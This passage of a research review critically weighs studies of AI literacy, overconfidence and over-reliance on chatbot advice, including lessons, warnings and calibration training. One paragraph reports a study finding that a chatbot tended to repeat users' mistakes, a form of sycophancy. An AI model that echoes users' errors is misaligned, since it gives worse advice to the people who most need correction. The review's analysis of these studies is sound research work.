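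This is at most weak support for the idea that a little learning inflates people's opinion of their knowledge. The researchers compared each teacher with the sample average on two different scales, so "overestimation" here means ranking higher on one than on the other. Some people will always do so when two measures are only weakly related. Teachers had also not been assigned at random to learn about AI, and the researchers conclude that earlier learning goes with fewer extreme mismatches between the scales.

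Self-ratings are so weakly linked to test scores that the ChatGPT result is almost no evidence about people who actually know more. If self-rated technical understanding correlates at 0.24 with scored knowledge, the highest figure among the teachers, and at 0.21 with overestimation, then the correlation between scored knowledge and overestimation could be almost anything from −0.9 to 1. The published correlation is therefore consistent with knowledgeable people overestimating far more than others or far less.

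No study seems to have measured both people's AI literacy, using a scored test, and how much they overestimate a score they achieved with AI. Some research that Verí reviews comes close. In one study, 83 people took a scored test of generative AI, rated their own skill with ChatGPT and did tasks with AI help. The test predicted their performance better than the self-rating did. This finding concerns people's actual scores, but overestimation also depends on their estimates. Knowledge would reduce overestimation if it raised scores more than estimates, but the study does not show how it affects estimates.

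In another study, of 800 adults in Israel, people who knew more about how to judge AI's claims trusted generative AI less. On Tully and colleagues' scored tests, people who knew more about AI likewise tended to be less interested in using it. Both findings suggest that knowledgeable people would expect less of ChatGPT, and perhaps of their own results with it. The SNAIL correlation seems to imply the opposite, but participants did not estimate a score in either study.

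Some self-reports are informative. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking about AI, including how people check its output. People who scored higher were more accurate when fact-checking with a GPT-based assistant. People may find it easier to report honestly on what they do than on how well they understand something.

However, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* that self-reported views of generative AI and awareness of one's own thinking did not reliably predict how pupils at a French school used a chatbot or how well they answered science problems. The AI questionnaire covered trust and usefulness more than knowledge, and nobody had validated it for 13- to 15-year-olds.

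### Could overestimation also rise and then fall?

With a correlation of 0.21, overestimation could keep rising as AI literacy increases, level off, or rise and then fall as in Horowitz and Kahn's curve for switching answers.

In the invented example below, overestimation peaks at a moderate knowledge of AI, and real experts judge themselves best of all.

| Knowledge of AI | None | A little | Moderate | Good | Expert |
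|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimation (questions) | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Share of a public sample | 35% | 35% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Share of an evenly spread sample | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If the five levels are equally spaced and individuals vary as much as they did in Study 1, the public sample would give a correlation of 0.21 and an average overestimation of 3.5 questions, as Study 1 found. The evenly spread sample would give a correlation of about −0.07. The same curve underlies both samples, but the public sample has so few people on the falling side of the curve that a straight line fitted to it slopes up.

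The technical ratings in Study 1 averaged just below the midpoint of the SNAIL scale, and many people must have rated themselves at 5 or higher. But SNAIL is a questionnaire for non-experts, so a top rating doesn't require expert knowledge. Someone who has watched a few good videos about machine learning and someone who designs the systems can both agree with all 14 technical statements. A sample's ratings can therefore cover the whole scale even if hardly anyone in it knows enough to be on the falling side of a curve in real knowledge.

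Fernandes and colleagues have published their data and analysis scripts, so other researchers could look for a bend without running a new experiment. They could pool the roughly 490 ChatGPT users from both studies and apply Simonsohn's two-lines test. If a quarter of these people were past the peak, the test would have a good chance of detecting a decline only if the correlation among them was about −0.25 or stronger, so a negative result would not rule out a weaker decline.

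The analysis should treat estimates and scores separately. Average estimates were around 17 out of 20, so overestimation might level off among people with high AI literacy ratings just because their estimates couldn't go much higher.

The same data could help separate the rival explanations, because participants in Study 1 also estimated their own performance without AI and ChatGPT's performance alone. If people with high technical ratings gave high estimates for themselves without AI, that would suggest they rate generously in general. If they gave high estimates only for ChatGPT, faith in the AI would be the more likely explanation.

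These data measure self-rated understanding, so even a clear peak would not show how actual knowledge affects overestimation. To find that out, researchers would have to give people a scored AI test before the task, include a group working without AI, and recruit enough specialists to cover the upper end of the range.

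## Experiments that teach people about AI or about themselves

The nine-country curve and the ChatGPT correlations come from comparing people who already differed in what they knew, or thought they knew, about AI. In an experiment, researchers can instead assign a lesson at random. If a little knowledge causes people to rely on AI too much, a short lesson should make novices follow wrong advice more often. It should also make them reject correct advice less often, since Horowitz and Kahn theorize that novices start out averse to algorithms.

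The expected effect is small. According to Horowitz and Kahn's equation, someone whose AI background rises from 0.1 to 0.3 will switch in about 24% of rounds instead of about 22%. Because the adviser contradicts the first answer in only about half of all rounds, this is roughly five extra switches per 100 disagreements.

### A text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a written lesson on final-year students at ten Estonian high schools. All the students read a short introduction to ChatGPT's uses and strengths. A randomly chosen group also read that ChatGPT predicts the next word, saw examples of its mistakes, and got advice on writing prompts and checking facts. Among the students included in the analysis, the 19 who received the lesson spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading,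 compared with 0.9 minutes for the 17 in the control group.

The students then attempted eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Four of the answers were wrong. In one puzzle, four girls were aged 3, 8, 12 and 14 in some order, but ChatGPT's solution gave one girl's age as 6. Students either used ChatGPT's answer or rejected it and chose from four other answers.

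| | With the lesson | Without it | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7 (−27 to +13) |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% | +18 (+2 to +33) |

The intervals come from the published averages and standard deviations. Overall, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The lesson did not significantly reduce this share, but it made students reject more of the right answers.

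Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson made students distrust ChatGPT in general, because that should also have reduced their use of wrong answers. But the intervals are wide enough to allow for the result general distrust would produce, a drop of about 12 points in the use of both right and wrong answers. The lesson showed no sign of helping students tell right answers from wrong ones. Students who had the lesson used right answers about 14 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 25 points for students who did not have it.

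Many students may not have been able to solve the puzzles and check ChatGPT's answers, in which case knowing that it makes mistakes would have been of limited use to them. When they rejected a wrong answer, they chose the right one only 22 times out of 69, compared with about 17 expected from guessing among the four options.

The researchers also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson text. This removed hasty readers from the lesson group but not from the control group. Students who took longer over their decisions rejected more answers of both kinds, so the exclusions could have contributed to the result. After the exclusions, however, the two groups took about the same time to decide.

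In Puppart and Aru's study, students who had read the lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but hardly better informed about its limits, although much of the lesson was about those limits. Puppart and Aru did not test what the students had learned.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru acknowledge that Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance with a five-minute text on AI. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI's performance may drop on unfamiliar data. *Knowing About Knowing* describes a related study by Chiang and colleagues, in which a tutorial on machine learning reduced over-reliance only among people who were good at the task.

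### A two-hour workshop

Clerc and colleagues taught a much longer lesson, a two-hour workshop, to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. It covered how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils also practised judging prompts, checking answers and asking again, using tasks unlike those in the later test.

Two days later, pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils used the suggested prompt or wrote their own, judged the chatbot's answer, asked follow-up questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer.

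| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked follow-ups after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

When judging the answers, workshop pupils were also better at distinguishing those from complete prompts from those from incomplete ones. The two self-report questionnaires had almost no correlation with pupils' final scores (0.01 and 0.04).

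The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups were not randomly assigned. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but the researchers had no measure of their ability in science. The statistical analysis accounted for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for pupils sharing a class and a teacher. Better science teaching in some classes could therefore look like an effect of the workshop.

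Absences add to the uncertainty, because another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which took place near the end of the school year. If they were less motivated, the remaining workshop group would look better than it should. The difference in follow-up questions is large enough that these problems may not explain all of it, but the one-point difference in final scores is much less certain.

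The experiment also measured something different from automation bias. The suggested prompts came from the researchers, so a pupil who rejected one was not rejecting the AI's advice. A follow-up question shows that a pupil was dissatisfied with an answer, but not that the pupil would have refused to use it.

### A one-sentence warning

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested a much shorter intervention. In their first experiment, 175 university students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. An AI labelled the first 60 samples and was wrong about all ten that had 40% dark and 60% light cells, but right about the other 50. Before starting, one randomly chosen group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

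The uninformed group made more and more errors on the ten mislabelled samples as the session continued. On the last five, students who had read the error warning made significantly fewer mistakes than the uninformed group. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but the groups given these two messages did not differ significantly on the same five samples (p = 0.997). The experiment provides better evidence that a warning is more effective than saying nothing.

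In a second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. In a third, with 243 people, participants who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than those who worked without the AI.

At the end of the first experiment, students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The uninformed group's average estimate of 22% was the closest to the true figure of 17%, although the AI's errors had influenced this group the most. A person can have a good idea of an AI's overall error rate without recognising its mistakes as they happen.

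### What the lessons imply for the curve

| Lesson | Length | Assignment | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on ChatGPT | About 4 minutes | Random | How it works, its mistakes, tips | No clear change in using wrong answers; more rejection of right ones |
| School workshop | 2 hours | By class timetable | The same topics, with practice in checking | More questioning of the chatbot |
| Warning | One sentence | Random | How often the AI is wrong | Fewer errors from following the AI |

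None of these lessons made people follow wrong advice more often. This counts against the idea that any brief introduction to AI makes novices over-rely on it.

The difficulty of checking the AI may matter more than length, which alone can't explain why one sentence worked when a four-minute text did not. In the diagnosis task, students had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before they could take part, so they could spot the AI's mistakes by eye. The puzzles required several steps of reasoning, and even students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers usually failed to find the right one.

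However, the lessons are a poor test of the curve because they all taught people that AI makes mistakes. In Horowitz and Kahn's theory, experts differ from less knowledgeable people in recognising AI's limits.

The short control text in the Estonian experiment was closer to the theory's slight knowledge, because it described ChatGPT's strengths and left out its weaknesses. Students who read only this text used more of ChatGPT's answers, both right and wrong, than those who read the full lesson. This fits the falling half of the curve. But Puppart and Aru had no group that read nothing, so the experiment cannot show whether the control text increased reliance.

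The sample in the Estonian study was also far too small to detect the five-point rise that the curve predicts. It included 76 decisions about wrong answers with the lesson and 68 without it. An 80% chance of detecting that rise would require about 1,700 disagreements in each group, even if every decision were independent. The interval for the lesson's effect easily includes a rise of five points.

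*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people acted out the training of a language model. Afterwards, the 141 participants rated their AI literacy higher than the 133 people in a control group did (55.2 against 51.4). Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limits. Trust did not rise among the people who reported more literacy, although the theory would predict a rise for novices. A fall in stated trust may not change what people do, however.

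Short messages can also raise people's expectations of AI. In two experiments, with 470 and 604 people, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) found that a short video presenting chatbots as companions made viewers more likely to believe that chatbots have mental capacities such as intentions. The effects on reliance were mixed. Whether a lesson raises or lowers expectations may depend on what it says about AI, which a measure of only how much people know does not capture.

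Teaching people about AI can even change the quality of the advice a chatbot gives them. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that people whose first answers were poor received worse advice, because the chatbot tended to repeat their mistakes. A lesson on AI and prompting reduced this repetition but did not eliminate it. Experiments that give everyone the same advice, such as the aircraft task, cannot measure this benefit of knowledge.

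A direct test of the curve would randomly assign novices to no lesson, a short introduction that explains AI without warning people against it, or a long course. Everyone would then take a quiz, and the test would include human advice for comparison with AI advice. The theory predicts that people will follow wrong AI advice most often after the short introduction.

### Overrating oneself and overrating the AI

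Other experiments teach people about their own performance. These experiments' results are easy to misread because people can overestimate their score with an AI for opposite reasons.

Suppose Nora and Paul would each solve 10 of 20 problems alone, and an AI would solve 14. Both estimate that they solved 17 with the AI's help.

| | Expected score alone | Expected score of the AI | Behaviour | Actual score | Overestimation |
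|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 17 | 12 | Keeps her own answers | 10 | +7 |
| Paul | 10 | 17 | Copies the AI | 14 | +3 |

Nora overrates herself and ignores good advice from the AI. Paul judges himself correctly but overrates the AI, so he follows its mistakes. Making Nora less confident in her own answers would increase her reliance on the AI. Making Paul less confident in the result should reduce his reliance on it, if he lowers his opinion of the AI and not of himself.

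Participants in the first ChatGPT study overestimated the AI's performance by about four problems and their own by about two, which would encourage them to defer to the AI. The link between self-rated AI literacy and overestimation therefore does not show whether people who rate their literacy highly follow AI too much or too little.

General trust in an AI is also a poor guide to how much people rely on it. According to *Knowing About Knowing*, Schaffer and colleagues found that people who considered themselves very familiar with a strategy game expressed more trust in an AI assistant but relied on it less.

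### Do people who overestimate themselves rely less on AI?

In *Knowing About Knowing*, Gaole He, Lucie Kuiper and Ujwal Gadiraju gave 249 people logic problems in two batches of six. Participants answered each problem, saw an AI's answer and then made a final choice. The researchers had fixed the AI's answers in advance so that four of every six were right. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct.

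The researchers divided participants by whether they had underestimated, correctly estimated or overestimated their score on the first batch:

| First batch | Underestimated | Correct | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected their answer when the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |
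| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |

The overestimators switched to the AI's answer less often and missed many corrections. The researchers concluded that overestimating one's own ability leads people to rely too little on AI. However, overestimators were no better at keeping their right answers when the AI was wrong. Each batch contained only two wrong recommendations, so the figures for those cases are rough.

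The cause could also run the other way, because ignoring a fairly good adviser lowers people's scores and so turns some of them into overestimators. Suppose two people would each get two of the six problems right alone, and both guess that they got four right with the AI. The one who follows the AI throughout scores four and appears to have perfect self-knowledge, while the one who ignores it scores two and appears to overestimate by two.

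To avoid this problem, researchers would have to ask people how well they expect to do alone, compare their predictions with their scores on a separate set of problems, and only then measure how they use advice.

### A tutorial on one's own mistakes

Between the two batches, all participants worked through four more problems. A random half received a tutorial that showed the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The AI was right on two of these problems and wrong on the other two, so the tutorial could reveal the AI's mistakes as well as the participants'.

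The 87 people who received the tutorial after misjudging their first score were off by an average of 1.67 problems before it and 1.14 after. The researchers describe the tutorial as highly effective at improving self-assessment. But because they selected people who were wrong the first time, regression to the mean would bring many of those people closer to the truth on a second attempt even without the tutorial.

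A simple calculation shows how large this could be. About 37 others in the tutorial groups had estimated their first score exactly, and including them brings the average error on the first batch to about 1.17. If people's errors on the two batches were unrelated, we would expect the 87 to average about 1.17 on the second batch even without a tutorial. People's errors are probably somewhat consistent, so the tutorial may have helped, but the before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that it did.

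The same problem affects the results for reliance. After the tutorial, people who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% correct to 55%, while those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%. The researchers suggest that the tutorial made the first group overconfident or averse to the AI. But people who score better than they expected have often been lucky, so their scores would tend to fall even without a tutorial.

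This selection does not affect a comparison of everyone who received the tutorial with everyone who did not. In that comparison, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or on any measure of reliance in the second batch, at the study's strict threshold of 0.0125. The closest to significance was how often people accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer (p = 0.031). This is weaker evidence for the tutorial than Kruger and Dunning's 1999 study provided for their training. In that study, students randomly assigned to training became much better at judging their earlier answers.

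### Training confidence answer by answer

When people decide whether to take advice, training them to judge how confident to be in each answer should help more than training them to estimate their total score. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried the first kind of training in *Are You Really Sure?*, with people who predicted others' incomes from short profiles.

They measured how well confidence matched accuracy by grouping predictions with similar confidence, then averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and the share of its predictions that were right. For example, if someone makes ten predictions with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then makes ten with 60% confidence and gets six right, the gaps are 20 points and zero, for an average of 10 points. Perfect calibration would give an average of zero.

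The researchers first compared three training methods with no training, using 241 people who worked without AI. One method asked people to think of reasons their answer might be wrong, another had them bet coins on their answer, and the third gave feedback on their confidence and accuracy. Thinking of reasons and getting feedback both improved calibration, while betting did not. People without training had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two successful groups did.

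The next experiment tested how feedback training affects reliance on AI. A random 57 of 117 participants received the training, and then everyone made predictions with an AI that displayed its own confidence and was right 75% of the time. Trained participants were better calibrated, gave more accurate final answers, and were less likely to end up rejecting correct advice, but they were no less likely to follow wrong advice.

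Some of this improvement probably came from learning the task. The feedback session gave trained participants extra practice, and their first answers, given before they saw any advice, were more accurate. People whose first answer is right already agree with correct advice, so they have fewer chances to reject it. The two groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, which was accuracy when the first answer and the AI disagreed.

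When trained participants disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, but they made more errors than untrained participants when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Better self-knowledge is therefore of limited help with a chatbot that sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

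### Learning where a language model fails

People can also learn which kinds of questions an AI tends to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people these patterns, then had them answer multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The teaching did not make their answers more accurate.

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy was the wrong test, because someone may correctly decide not to trust the AI on a question and still be unable to answer it, as happened with many of the Estonian students. They instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and decided again for the same questions.

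Eighteen of the 20 participants became better at anticipating when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without graduate training in computer science gained more than those with it. But the study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, because most people in an online pilot had misunderstood the task or not taken it seriously.

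The lesson also misled people on some subjects. Their accuracy at predicting failures fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% for global facts. Stringham and colleagues found that participants had applied descriptions to questions that did not clearly match them.

A pattern is worth teaching only if it accounts for many of a model's errors and the model fails often enough when the pattern applies. Stringham and colleagues define a pattern's "coverage" as the share of all errors that fit it, and its "error ratio" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones on questions that fit it. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them on unit conversion questions, and answers another 40 unit conversion questions correctly. Unit conversion then has a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 0.5,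 so the model fails on one such question in three.

Using that ratio as the minimum, the researchers looked for weak areas in 4,900 school maths problems. GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A person who had learned to avoid GPT-3.5-turbo on all five topics, and then treated GPT-4o the same way, would avoid it on at least four topics where it was right more than two-thirds of the time.
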